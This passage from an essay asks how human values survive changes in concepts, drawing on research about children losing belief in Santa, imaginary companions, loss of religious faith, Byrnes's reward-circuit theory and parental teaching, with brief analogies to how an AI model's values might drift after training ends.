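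Armstrong thinks no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail. One of his favourite examples of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the people who call it a success inherited the later concept. It is also harder to ask someone else to choose between candidate extrapolations when they are abstract. A person can look at two faces and say which is happy, but may have no ready answer when asked to choose between lawful and good.

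Crain describes a boy in this position. Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt told a Sunday school class about Mr. Jones, who needed to get his badly injured son to hospital and asked a stranger for his car. The stranger refused because he had an appointment, so Mr. Jones took the car by force. One boy thought the stranger could be charged with murder if the son died, but another pupil pointed out that the stranger had broken no law. The first boy accepted this but still felt that the stranger had done something wrong, and couldn't say what. He had discovered that *wrong* and *illegal* were different, but had no new account of what made an act wrong. Blatt told him that the stranger had broken God's laws, which settled the matter for as long as the boy believed in God.

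## When a believed-in being turns out not to exist

If the boy in Blatt's class later stopped believing in God, he would again be sure that the stranger had done wrong but unable to say why. Yet none of his concepts would have split, as *well-behaved* can. He would still know what God was supposed to be like, but would think that nobody fitted the description.

Learning that a believed-in being doesn't exist differs from conceptual change, because the child keeps much the same kinds and discovers that one of them is empty. A six-year-old may think of Santa Claus as a kind old man who brings presents on Christmas Eve, and at nine she can describe him just as well. If another child tells her he isn't real, she will understand at once, even if she refuses to believe it. Eliza, by contrast, couldn't follow her mother's explanation of statues because she lacked the distinction it depended on.

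The consequences for a goal also differ. Suppose Dai's robot had kept its old model of the world but learned that the house had never contained any coins. It could still represent coins and wouldn't crash, but every plan for collecting them would score zero. Similarly, when a girl who wants to make Santa happy finds out that he doesn't exist, her wish still makes sense, but nothing she does can fulfil it.

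### How children find out about Santa

Carl Anderson played Santa for several years while working on a doctorate at the University of Texas, and wrote down what children said to him. He and the psychologist Norman Prentice later published *Encounter with reality* (1994), based on interviews with 52 children who no longer believed in Santa and on questionnaires for their parents. The children had typically found out at about age seven, and most had already had doubts. According to The New Republic's *Surprising Academic Data on What Happens When Kids Learn the Truth*, 54 per cent had worked it out themselves, parents had told another 33 per cent, and the rest had learned through a combination of the two.

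The children described mainly positive reactions. Some felt sad, disappointed or angry, but only mildly and briefly, and those who heard the truth from their parents were no more upset than those who worked it out. The parents took it harder, with 40 per cent saying they felt sad when their child found out and only 6 per cent saying they were glad.

For a larger project, *Debunking the Santa myth* (2024), University of Texas at Dallas psychologist Candice Mills and her team interviewed 48 children aged 6 to 15 and 44 of their parents, and asked 383 adults what they remembered. The average age of disbelief was about eight among both the children and the surveyed adults. Most participants said that what other people told them had contributed to their disbelief, and some had noticed something odd or worked it out by reasoning. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Kids Learn the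 Truth About Santa, Anything Can Happen* describes a group of cousins who poured flour in front of the chimney to catch Santa's footprints. The parents avoided the trap, but the children later saw them filling the stockings.

About a third of the children and half of the adults reported some negative feelings. Among the children this was usually sadness, though about one in six said they had been angry. Nearly half said they had been happy, and many were proud of having worked it out. The bad feelings were mostly brief. Prospect's *The Santa Claus delusion* (2024) reports that, according to the parents, they lasted no more than a day for a quarter of the children, and between a week and a month in a few cases. A few participants remembered feeling bad for up to a year.

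The sample was only 48 children, so the true share with negative feelings could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. Some participants were also recalling events from years before, and young children remember their own past beliefs badly. But both studies found that most children get over the discovery quickly, and faulty memory is unlikely to have produced the same result in both.

Children whose parents had done more to promote Santa were more likely to feel bad. They may have been upset about something other than Santa, such as the effort their parents had put into deceiving them. Among the adults, those who remembered only negative feelings tended to have found out later, more suddenly and from somebody else. A child who has doubted for a year has had time to get used to the idea that Santa isn't real.

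### Santa, Christmas and parents

A child who believes in Santa may love him, enjoy Christmas Eve, behave well because he is watching, and trust the parents who told her about him. Only the love is directed at Santa himself, and researchers know least about it. Some children evidently feel it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Santa's Making List, Checking It Twice for Thesis* (1986), Anderson described children who hugged his leg and told him that their parents were divorced or that their grandmother had died. The studies asked how children felt when they found out Santa wasn't real, but not whether they still felt fond of Santa a year later, so a child who was sad for a day could have kept her affection or lost it.

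Gratitude may be easier to preserve, because somebody did fill the stockings. A child who was grateful to Santa can be grateful to her parents instead. This would explain some of the happy reactions, but nobody seems to have asked about this either.

The Santa custom clearly survives. In Anderson's study, 75 per cent of the children said they would definitely teach their own children to believe in Santa, 17 per cent were unsure and 8 per cent said they wouldn't. Mills and colleagues found that the vast majority of both children and adults meant to celebrate Santa with their own children or already did, including some adults who had been upset as children to learn he wasn't real.

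The enjoyment that seems to persist may have changed. One child interviewed by Mills's team was proud of knowing something that younger siblings didn't and said, "I was trusted enough to keep a secret." Helping adults deceive a younger brother is a different pleasure from receiving presents from a magical stranger, even if both belong to Christmas. Children also keep receiving presents, so a child whose enjoyment faded in October would have good reason to recover it in December. To find out whether the enjoyment could survive without the presents, researchers would need families that stopped filling stockings as soon as a child stopped believing.

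Children's behaviour at Christmas is a poor guide to what they believe or feel. More than half of the children in Anderson's study kept pretending to believe in Santa after they had stopped believing. Some did it for fun or for younger siblings, some to please their parents, and some because they were afraid of getting no presents.

Trust in parents is more likely to suffer, but few children reported feeling lied to or betrayed. Anderson said that many of the children felt tricked but few felt lied to, and that those few were the most upset. Medical Xpress (2008) describes an 1896 study and a 1979 repeat of it. In 1896, 22 per cent of children were disappointed to learn the truth about Santa, but only 2 per cent felt betrayed by their parents. In 1979, the figures were 39 and 6 per cent.

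More recent figures suggest that some children do lose trust in their parents when they learn the truth about Santa. Motherly's *Discovering the truth about Santa not as damaging to kids* reports that 21 per cent of the children in Mills's study trusted their parents less afterwards and 2 per cent trusted them more. Koenfucius's (2023) blog summary of the same study, *How beliefs are abandoned… or not*, reports that children's trust did not fall, which may be true on average but not of every child. In a University of Exeter survey of adults, 15 per cent remembered feeling betrayed, and 30 per cent said that believing in Santa had affected their trust in adults.

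A child can also be angry because one of their values has survived. *The truth behind Santa Claus, as seen by grown-ups* (Hajela, 2024) describes an eight-year-old boy in California who learned the truth at school, accused his mother of lying and stayed in the car screaming and crying. His parents had taught him that telling the truth mattered above all, and he applied this to them. He still enjoyed Christmas in later years and helped keep the secret from his six-year-old brother, although this meant deceiving him.

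Some children stop believing in more than one being. One participant in Mills's study remembered being devastated that "there really was no magic anywhere". About three-quarters of the parents said that their children had also begun to doubt the Tooth Fairy or the Easter Bunny. A child who stops believing in all of these at once has lost every member of a kind, and if she valued living in a world with magic in it, she has lost more than a child who was fond only of Santa. The difference between an empty kind and a changed ontology is therefore partly a matter of degree.

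A change in how children think may set off their doubts. In work described in NHPR's *Santa Clues* (2014), Andrew Shtulman and Rachel InKyung Yoo suggest that children become sceptical as they get better at telling impossible events from unlikely ones. A five-year-old may think that flying reindeer are merely rare. Even so, when she stops believing in Santa at eight, she gives up a belief about one man and keeps the concepts she used to think about him.

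### The princess in the empty chair

Santa is also supposed to know who has been naughty. If children behave well only because they think he is watching, they should stop once they no longer believe in him. Jared Piazza, Jesse Bering and Gordon Ingram tested the effect of an imagined watcher in *Princess Alice is watching you* (2011). Children aged five to six and eight to nine had to follow rules while doing a difficult task. The experimenter left the room, and a hidden camera recorded what they did. Some children were alone, some had a real adult watching them, and some had been told that an invisible person called Princess Alice was there with them.

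Children who said they believed in Princess Alice held out longer before cheating, even after the researchers controlled for temperament. When the researchers excluded the sceptics, Alice deterred cheating as effectively as a real adult did. The sceptics cheated only after checking that nobody was there.

The experiment shows how a belief can produce good behaviour without any value behind it. A girl who follows the rules because of Alice may care about the rules, about Alice's opinion or about getting caught. If she stops believing and starts cheating, she probably didn't care about the rules. At most, the researchers randomised which children heard about Alice, not which children believed in her, so believers may have differed from sceptics in ways other than temperament. A later thesis, *Development of inhibition as a function of the presence*, found that children with a more developed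 theory of mind were more likely to believe in Alice. An invisible watcher may mean more to a child who understands that other people can know what she has done. If so, conceptual change can lead children to start believing in a being as well as to stop.

Santa seems to be a much weaker deterrent than Alice, perhaps because he isn't in the room. *Children's belief in Santa Claus and Moral behavior* (Kapitany, Francis and colleagues, 2025) collected reports from 440 British parents of children aged four to nine, in November and again in the week before Christmas. The children's behaviour improved slightly as Christmas approached, but belief in Santa alone didn't predict good behaviour. Taking part in Christmas rituals did, particularly for good deeds that nobody had asked for, though parents who put a lot of effort into Christmas may also judge their children more kindly in December. Still,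 if belief in Santa has so little effect on behaviour, children shouldn't behave much worse when they stop believing. Adults' memories are more mixed. In the Exeter survey, according to TimesLIVE's *Here's what age most kids stop believing in Santa* (2018), 34 per cent said believing had improved their behaviour, while 47 per cent said the threat of the naughty list had made no difference.

### Companions known to be pretend

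Children can also become attached to beings they never believed in. An imaginary companion is an invisible friend, or a doll or toy with a personality, that a child talks to and plays with for months. Between 28 and 65 per cent of children aged 5 to 12 report having one, according to *From Phenomenology to Neurophysiological Understanding of Hallucinations in Children and Adolescents*. Most of these companions give children pleasure, and children can usually summon them at will, though some are disobedient.

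Children with imaginary companions generally know that the companions aren't real. *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia* notes that some children say they can see or hear an invisible friend but understand that the friend is imaginary. Even three-year-olds can tell fantasy from reality, and more imaginative children are better at it. In *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children*, the companions still relieved loneliness, helped children manage their feelings and guided them on good and bad behaviour.

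Affection for an imaginary friend therefore doesn't depend on believing that the friend exists, so no discovery about the world threatens it. This suggests that a child might stay fond of Santa by pretending about him, as she might with a doll, while knowing who buys the presents. She would still use the old idea, but as pretense rather than belief, which is a form of coexistence. Mills told Hajela that children still enjoy getting presents from Santa even though they know he isn't real.

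But pretence can't replace everything that belief supplied. Hopes that depend on what a being will do can't survive the discovery that it doesn't exist. If a child asked Santa to bring her father home, a pretend Santa can't do it. Feelings that need only the idea of someone can survive, such as the comfort a lonely child may find in telling an imaginary friend about her day.

### Losing a god

Few children who stop believing in Santa go on to question their religion. About 10 per cent of the adults in Mills's study recalled that their doubts had spread to some religious texts, and only a few of these adults lost their faith. But loss of faith in God is a common example of a human ontological crisis, and far more can depend on a god than on Santa.

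Dai thought this a mild case. An ontology of gods, oneself, other people and inert matter hardly changes when the number of gods is set to zero. A change to an ontology of microscopic particles would be far greater, since neither oneself nor other people would be basic things in it.

A commenter replied that something that turns out not to be real is much harder to deal with than something that is real but not fundamental. If a dog consists of atoms, then in principle some arrangement of atoms is the dog, and a value that refers to dogs can refer to that arrangement. But a value that refers to God has nothing to refer to if God doesn't exist.

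Dai and the commenter seem to be measuring different things. Dai is right that a person's ontology changes little when they lose faith, because everything else in it stays the same, but even a small change can remove everything a value refers to, as the commenter says. How serious this is depends on how many of the person's other values relied on the being.

A second commenter described a believer who always chooses whichever act is less likely to displease God, and considers anything else only to break a tie. Suppose her neighbour needs a lift to hospital during a church service. If she thinks missing the service is even slightly more likely to displease God than refusing the lift, she will go to church, however ill the neighbour is. Once she stops believing, she thinks neither act can displease God, so every choice is a tie and her other values decide all of them. Her preferences are still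 well defined, but she may now do the opposite of what she did before. But if she had always believed that God wanted her to help her neighbours, she would have driven to the hospital even while she believed, and losing her faith would change very little.

Research on people who have left a religion suggests that the second case is common. Daryl Van Tongeren and others compared people who are religious, people who used to be and people who never were, in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. *Religious residue* reports that religious ways of thinking and behaving persist after people stop identifying with a religion. For example, people who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Emma Young, writing about the research for the British Psychological Society, points out that many non-religious people volunteer too. Volunteering may be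 part of how someone sees herself whatever she believes about God, in which case the habit never depended on religion.

People can also leave a religion and still believe in God. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*, Van Tongeren explains that some people leave because they stop believing, but others leave because they feel no connection to God, don't live by the rules or have fallen out with their community. Some American evangelicals gave up the label after the 2016 election and may well have kept their belief in God. If many of the former members in the study still believed, God remained part of their ontology, so their cases don't test whether values survive the loss of that belief. A better test would include only people who had stopped believing and ask them about the values they used to justify by appeal to God.

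Some of what persists is unwelcome. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) discusses negative religious beliefs that linger in people who have left religion. A study by Gervais and others, which appears in *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal* (Bownds, 2025), found that even atheists in largely secular societies intuitively prefer religious belief to atheism. Some of those atheists may never have been religious, so they could have picked up this preference from their culture.

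For some people the loss is severe but short. Another participant in the discussion of Dai's argument described two weeks of depression after giving up the idea that the universe has a meaning, and was surprised that something so abstract mattered so much. The participant recovered by reasoning that people care about things because their genes and brains make them care, and that this was reason enough to go on caring.

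## Innate reward systems as an explanation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, also bases his theory of human values on the idea that people care about things because their brains make them care. Children rebuild their concepts of life, minds and wrongness, but on his account the circuits that make a hug pleasant and a scream distressing stay much the same. If a value faded when its concept changed, the circuits that first produced it could then produce it again.

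### Two parts of the brain

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of the theory, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain and includes the cortex, starts life with random connections. It learns a model of the world by predicting upcoming sensory input. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes specify how its circuits work. It supplies reward, pain, hunger and other drives, which shape what a person comes to want.

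The steering subsystem also has its own crude senses. A mouse will run for cover when a dark shape grows larger overhead, as a swooping bird does. The mouse's genes can wire a detector for such shapes directly to running away, but they couldn't do the same with its learned idea of a bird, for the reason Turner gave about *death*. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. When somebody insults you, a pattern of activity in your cortex represents the insult, but it has no label that the steering subsystem could respond to.

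Byrnes's solution is a set of trained predictors that link the two subsystems. Each predictor learns from experience which patterns in the learning subsystem go with a particular innate reaction. Someone who has been punched in the stomach will cringe at the thought of it happening again, and the thought of somebody else being punched is similar enough to set off a weaker cringe. The steering subsystem thus receives a sign of how another person feels without containing any concept of stomachs or people. Innate circuits can respond to that sign with distress or with reward, since a rival's pain may be pleasant.

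In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts these social rewards by whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you. His "sympathy reward" makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. His "approval reward" makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you. Both effects reverse with enemies. A girl who comforts a crying playmate may feel relief from sympathy reward, and pleasure from approval reward when her mother notices.

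Much of this is conjecture. The hypothalamus is small and lies deep in the brain, so ordinary scans show little about it. But Byrnes is not the only one who thinks evolved signals train the cortex. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, presents a view its author has argued for since 2016, that the brain probably has many such signals, each suited to something an animal needs to learn.

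### How a lost value could return

Suppose the girl who loves her dog has a new concept of an animal, and none of her affection has carried over to it. A simple learning rule shows how she could recover it:

w ← w + α(r − w·φ′)φ′

As before, φ′ lists the dog's features under her new concepts and w holds their weights. The reward she gets from being with him is r, and the reward she expects is w·φ′, so the bracket measures how far the actual reward is above or below the expected one. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference she learns at once. The rule is a simplified form of temporal-difference learning, which also counts rewards still to come. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the brain updates its desires in a similar way.

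In an example with a single feature (φ′ = 1), a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the child's weight starts at 0. The first time she plays with the dog, she expects no reward and receives 1, so the weight rises to 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after the second time and 0.875 after the third. Her affection recovers because her reward signal survived the change in her concepts. If the signal had disappeared along with her old concept, the weight would stay at 0, and she would not regain her affection for this dog however much she learned about dogs.

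A reward of 0 is different from having no reward signal. Suppose half of her affection for the dog survived (w = 0.5), but he has grown old and snappish, and playing with him now brings a reward of 0. Then w falls to 0.25 and then to 0.125, whereas with no signal it would have stayed at 0.5. Lifelong reward can therefore erode a value as well as restore it. According to *Social drives 1*, desires last only if they match a lasting pattern in the reward. For example, someone who finds a favourite activity completely miserable might try it once more, but probably not ten times.

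In the terms used earlier, the girl has relearned her value, but researchers might never see it dip. If her concepts change slowly, each week might remove a tenth of the weight, while each afternoon with the dog restores half of what is missing. One afternoon would then bring the weight from 0.9 to 0.95, and a second would bring it to 0.975. Her affection would look stable however often anyone tested it, although it would still depend on the dog being good company. To find out whether children relearn the value this way, researchers would need to study children who were separated from their pets during the years when they rebuilt their idea of an animal.

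Reward can also help determine which features a child values after a concept splits. If *active* has split into *living* and *moves by itself*, the dog has both features, and one afternoon with him raises the weight on each from 0 to 0.5. He is worth 1 again, but the vacuum cleaner and the tree are now worth 0.5 each. When she next plays with the vacuum cleaner and gets no reward, the weight on *moves by itself* falls to 0.25. Another afternoon with the dog raises that weight to 0.375 and the weight on *living* to 0.625. If she keeps alternating between the two, nearly all the weight ends up on *living*. The tree is then worth almost as much as the dog, though playing with it and getting no reward would lower its value.

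Byrnes thinks people settle unfamiliar moral cases in a similar way, by considering them from several angles and noticing how each one makes them feel. More praise for honesty wouldn't help Armstrong's well-behaved girl decide whether to care about the law or about goodness. But if picturing Heinz's dying wife distresses her, that feeling gives her a reason to choose that didn't come from her upbringing. Her feelings may still favour the wrong answer, since she would feel less for a druggist whose business was failing.

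### Motives and their objects

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that innate motives require innate concepts. They observe that the senses don't reveal what a thing is worth. The same infant is a child to care for to its parent, a meal to a predator and a home to a parasite. A learner that only looked for patterns in what it saw and heard could find out everything about the infant and still have no reason to feed it. Some values must therefore come from the animal's own design.

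A value also has to apply to something. If evolution makes an animal prefer to keep its distance from snakes, it must also give the animal some way of recognising them, which Tooby and colleagues count as a skeletal concept of a snake. The animal must also keep track of how far away the snake is, and of how much worse it is for the snake to be near than far. It becomes more afraid of snakes when it sees one of its own kind react to them with fear, but seeing the same reaction to rabbits doesn't make it more afraid of rabbits. One such system couldn't serve every purpose, because choosing friends and choosing food depend on different qualities, such as kindness and flavour.

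These innate concepts can contain very little information. Tooby and colleagues expect natural selection to supply the simplest cue that identifies the right objects and to leave the rest to learning. In principle, a developing brain could use a single cue to distinguish men from women, and the much richer concepts that adults have could develop from it.

This narrows the disagreement with Byrnes. He holds that the learning subsystem builds all its concepts from scratch, whereas Tooby and colleagues treat concepts and motives as parts of one inherited structure. But a face detector in the brainstem works much like a thin innate concept. On either view, the cue precedes the child's theories, and none of them replaces it. A ten-year-old who now thinks of animals as bodies that need food and air may still respond to big eyes and a whimper as she did at four.

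The argument is convincing, but it leaves open which values are innate. Tooby and colleagues say the real dispute is over how large the innate core must be. A child born liking only warmth, food and company could grow attached to a dog by association, without any innate concern for animals. As evidence for a larger core, Tooby and colleagues note that children in American cities often fear snakes, spiders and the dark but rarely fear cars or stoves, which are more likely to hurt them. They also note that children resist many of the values adults press on them. But fear of snakes is poor evidence about kindness or fairness, and children can learn values their parents dislike from other children.

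### Predictors and drifting concepts

Many values depend on more than a simple cue. Loyalty to an absent friend, for example, requires a predictor that recognises a learned concept, and the predictor could stop recognising that concept as it changes. A reader raised this problem with Byrnes in an online discussion about goslings, which fix on their mother between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and then follow her. Byrnes had suggested that a predictor learns what she looks like during those hours and never changes afterwards. The reader objected that the gosling's other learning continues, so a fixed predictor would slowly become less accurate. Parents go on loving a baby who grows up to look quite different, so their predictors must somehow adjust. The same problem would arise in a fast-learning AI system with any predictor meant to keep it kind.

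Byrnes replied that drift might not be a serious problem for brains, which are less prone than artificial networks to lose old learning when they learn something new. If it was serious, he doubted that a predictor could correct itself, because it would have no independent signal of whether it was right. Suppose that whenever the predictor's confidence that it has found the mother exceeds 95 per cent, it adjusts itself to raise that confidence to 100 per cent. This might keep it fixed on her while the gosling's concepts changed, or gradually make it respond to patterns in noise. Byrnes thought an older goose might instead switch to another mechanism, such as a liking for familiar geese. Another reader doubted that goslings have this problem, since a mother goose looks much the same all her life.

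The learning rule shows why ground truth matters. In the simplest case without it, a predictor supplies its own target, so r equals w·φ′, the bracket is 0, and the weight never changes. A weight of 0.8 stays at 0.8, and a weight that new concepts have wiped to 0 stays at 0. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that some fears sustain themselves this way. The idea of a spider causes alarm, and because nothing in the brain marks the alarm as a mistake, a person can meet thousands of harmless spiders without growing calmer. Such a fear persists without relearning, but only while the person's concept of a spider stays the same.

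Compassion may be better protected. Byrnes proposes a predictor that learns to recognise when you are thinking about a person, and that updates only while your brainstem detects a face, a voice or a touch. When you are alone, it keeps working but stops learning, so you can care about a friend who is far away without unlearning that concern. When a child begins to understand false beliefs at about four, she is still surrounded by faces and voices, so the predictor has many chances to learn to respond to her new concept of a person.

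In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that the innate detectors also seem to respond to charismatic animals. If he is right, concern for people should survive conceptual change best and concern for pets nearly as well. Concern for plants, which have no face or voice, should need some other support, such as their beauty or adults' approval. Villarroel's children, who objected to carving a tree before they knew that it was alive, could have objected for either of these reasons. Neldner's results fit less well, because older children cared less about cats than younger ones did, even though a cat's face hadn't changed.

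### Evidence for innate social values

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, looks for three signs that people are born with some piece of knowledge: natural selection would probably have favoured it, people everywhere have it, and it appears in infancy before there has been much chance to learn it. He warns that innate traits can still change. People are born disliking bitter tastes, for example, but can learn to enjoy them.

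Early appearance is the hardest of the three to establish for social values. The best-known evidence comes from Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, who reported in 2007 that infants preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill. A large replication across many laboratories has since found no such preference, which weakens the case that babies judge how others behave before anyone teaches them to. That result is less of a problem for Byrnes's theory, because a six-month-old could have working circuits for sympathy without understanding what the puppets are doing. But his theory is compatible with both results, so neither supports it. The infants in Paulus's study didn't clearly respond to another person's pain until their second year, by which time they had been learning from other people for many months.

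Comparisons of twins can show whether genes contribute to differences between people. Byrnes points out that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities, and that growing up in different families in the same country makes little difference. But this evidence is about personality in general. Even a twin study of empathy could miss an innate source of concern, because a sympathy circuit that all children shared equally would cause no differences between them. Genes might also make some children more sympathetic by making them calmer, without affecting reward. Byrnes grants that culture matters too. He thinks an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals.

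People who lack an innate signal provide a more direct test. In the discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes mentions people who can't feel pain, either from birth or because of leprosy. They are often careless about injuring themselves, even when they know they will suffer for it later. Leprosy is the more revealing case because it can numb the hands of adults who had normal feeling for years and learned to protect their hands. If these adults then become careless, a value has weakened after its source disappeared, even though their concept of injury stayed the same. Byrnes mentions this only in passing, and people with numb hands may also hurt them because they don't notice the injury.

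He explains sociopaths similarly, as people who get very little sympathy reward or approval reward. This would fit the boys with callous-unemotional traits whom Alice Jones studied. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence of weak reward is callous behaviour, so researchers would need to measure the reward separately.

Studying brain damage in infancy might not get around this problem, because the results would be hard to interpret. Byrnes places many of the trained predictors in the prefrontal cortex. A child who lost part of that area early might have healthy reward circuits but no way to connect them with what she learns about people. If she grew up without guilt or concern for others, researchers would learn that she had needed the connection, but not whether the rewards themselves were innate.

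### Steady rewards and changing values

Even if reward circuits last for life, the values they support can change. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, but helping is only one way to stop the unpleasantness. You can also look away, persuade yourself that the sufferer is fine, or come to see them as an enemy, a sort of machine or somebody unimportant. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things. The British adults who mentioned humane slaughter when they justified eating meat may have been persuading themselves that the animals didn't suffer. If so, they still had their childhood sympathy for animals, and it gave them a motive for that belief.

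The effects of approval reward depend on what other people approve of, so two children with identical circuits could acquire opposite values if one's friends admired kindness and the other's admired toughness. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argued that approval reward can keep people enforcing a norm but can't be what made them start, particularly when the norm is harmless, such as a rule about fashion. Byrnes called this good pushback and suggested that the process begins with causes that aren't social.

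A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought that people learn most of their morality from culture. The commenter argued that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. The idea of impartial concern for everyone's welfare hardly existed before the eighteenth century, yet some people now feel that concern strongly. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because of innate drives, for instance a drive to copy those they admire. He also argued that every moral movement draws on feelings such as compassion, spite or indignation, and that nobody campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves. Both could be right if innate rewards limit which values can catch on and culture selects among them. The rewards could then stay the same for thousands of years while attitudes to slavery reversed.

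### When the reward stops

A child's reward circuits stay active for life, whereas an AI model's training signal usually stops when its developers release it. The closest parallel in nature is the gosling, which learns whom to follow in a few hours and then keeps what it has learned. If a model developed new concepts after training, it would have no reward signal to supply r in the learning rule, just as the girl's weight would stay at 0 without reward. Byrnes suggests that a future machine might abandon a confused concept, build new ones and give them a neutral value, which would leave it indifferent to what it had valued before.

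Keeping the reward active has its own dangers. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma. If a system keeps learning from its reward, new technology will eventually create situations where the reward no longer matches what the designers intended. If it stops learning from its reward, its concepts will keep changing until its earlier training no longer has its original meaning. People can also have reason to distrust their own rewards. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he expects that smoking would make him want more of them, and he doesn't want to acquire that desire.

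Pope doubts that values need so much reinforcement, because he thinks learners attach each value to many overlapping concepts. Suppose the girl's affection for her dog rests on five features with a weight of 0.2 each. If a new theory of biology removes one of them, her affection falls from 1 to 0.8 and stays there without further reward. It would fall to 0 only if the change removed all five, and even Carey claims that children's concepts change only locally. This would explain how a value could survive without its original source, and it could apply to machines as well as to people. A model also largely stops revising its concepts once training ends, so its values may have to survive less change than a child's do.

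The two views make different predictions about a learner that keeps acquiring concepts after its rewards stop. Pope's account implies that most of its values will last, while Byrnes expects them to lose their meaning. Leprosy doesn't show which view is right, because a person with numb hands who touches a hot pan still learns that it doesn't hurt. Ordinary childhood can't show this either, because children keep learning what they enjoy as they learn what the world contains.

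## Adult teaching and correction as an explanation

Adults also keep telling children what to care about. A mother who asked her four-year-old daughter to be gentle with the dog will probably ask again when the girl is ten. By then the girl thinks of the dog as a living body, not just as something that acts. If her concern for the dog weakened while her concept of it was changing, her mother could restore that concern without noticing the change, since she has used the adult concept all along. On this hypothesis, values last through childhood because adults restate them in the child's new terms.

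On this account, children relearn their values, as they do on Byrnes's, but the signal comes from other people as well as from innate reward circuits. The two accounts differ most over values that adults don't share. Suppose a four-year-old feels as sorry for a broken robot vacuum cleaner as for a limping dog. Her parents will comfort the dog and throw out the vacuum cleaner, and if she loses her pity for machines, nobody will teach it to her again. If teaching is the main reason values survive, children should keep the concerns that adults support and lose many of the others.

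### How adults pass values on

The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways of disciplining a child who has hurt somebody. Parents can use force or punishment, turn cold towards the child, or explain how the act affected the victim, which Hoffman called induction. According to *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood*, he thought induction encouraged kindness best because it makes the child feel guilty out of sympathy for the victim. *The Associations between Perceived Parenting Styles, Empathy, and Altruistic Choices* describes a study in which children of parents who used induction were more empathic, and the more empathic children were kinder. But the link between induction and empathy may also arise because parents find it easier to reason with a child who already minds having hurt someone.

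Induction could help a value survive a conceptual change because it directs the child's attention to a particular victim. "You pushed Tom and now he's crying" makes sense to a child who understands only wishes and feelings. Once she understands beliefs, her father can add that Tom thought she was his friend. Eliza's mother, by contrast, explained statues using a distinction Eliza lacked, which only puzzled Eliza further. Adults can restate a value in new terms only once the child has begun to acquire them.

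Asking questions may get around this difficulty. Brownell, Svetlova and colleagues (2013), in *Socialization of Early Prosocial Behavior*, studied parents looking at picture books with their toddlers. The toddlers who helped and shared most readily had parents who more often asked them to name and explain the characters' emotions. The amount of explaining the parents did themselves didn't account for the difference. A parent who asks "Why is he sad?" doesn't need to know which concepts the child has. The child may answer "He fell over" at two and "He thinks nobody is coming" at six, each time connecting somebody's sadness with her current idea of a person.

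In *Here, there and everywhere*, Drummond, Paul and colleagues (2014) studied 38 children aged 18 to 30 months and also found that toddlers' helping was linked to their parents' talk about feelings and thoughts. Some parents teach through shared chores and praise. *Individual differences in toddlers' social understanding and prosocial behavior* cites research in which toddlers whose mothers supported their everyday helping were more helpful to an unfamiliar adult. In all these studies, parents may have taught more because their toddlers were already helpful.

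Experiments with older children give better evidence that adults can change how children behave. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes a mentoring programme that made children kinder than a control group, and the difference was still present two years later. In another study, children randomly assigned a preschool place favoured equality more in middle childhood. These programmes show that adults can strengthen a value while children's concepts are changing, but not that the value would have faded without the programmes.

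### One word, several concepts

Adults also keep using the same words as children's concepts change. Mia's father might say "That's not fair" when she gives Leo five stickers and Noor one, and say it again years later when she divides them equally although Noor did all the tidying up. The two complaints rely on different concepts of fairness. But if Mia wants to be fair, whatever that turns out to require, she can transfer her concern to the new concept as soon as she accepts that the word applies to it. In the model of the girl and her dog, *fair* would be a feature on both the old list and the new one, and its weight could stay the same while what counts as fair changed.

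*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that shows how strongly such words can affect children. Each child could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an absent, anonymous child. Before choosing, the child watched a video of a local adult talking about the choice. In one version, the adult called sharing "right" and "good to choose" and keeping both rewards "wrong" and "bad to choose". In a second version the adult reversed the labels, and in a third the adult said both options were OK.

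The researchers tested all three versions in six societies. Compared with the neutral words, the words in favour of sharing made the odds that a child would share about four times as high, and the words against sharing cut those odds to little more than a third. Adults can evidently direct a child's wish to do right towards an option the child has only just encountered.

This can help or harm the child's earlier values, because the words could encourage kindness or discourage it. A girl who cares about doing whatever people call "good" can keep that commitment but lose the kindness it once supported. Some of the children may not have cared about being good. House and colleagues suggest that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix, who already responded to the videos at about four, may have taken the words to mean "what adults want you to do".

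A shared word is also not enough to determine what to do when its meaning splits, as it does for Armstrong's well-behaved girl. To find out how much a word contributes, researchers could teach two groups the same new idea of fairness, calling it "fair" with one group and using an invented name with the other. If only the first group began to care about it, the value would have transferred because of the word.

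### Growing into local custom

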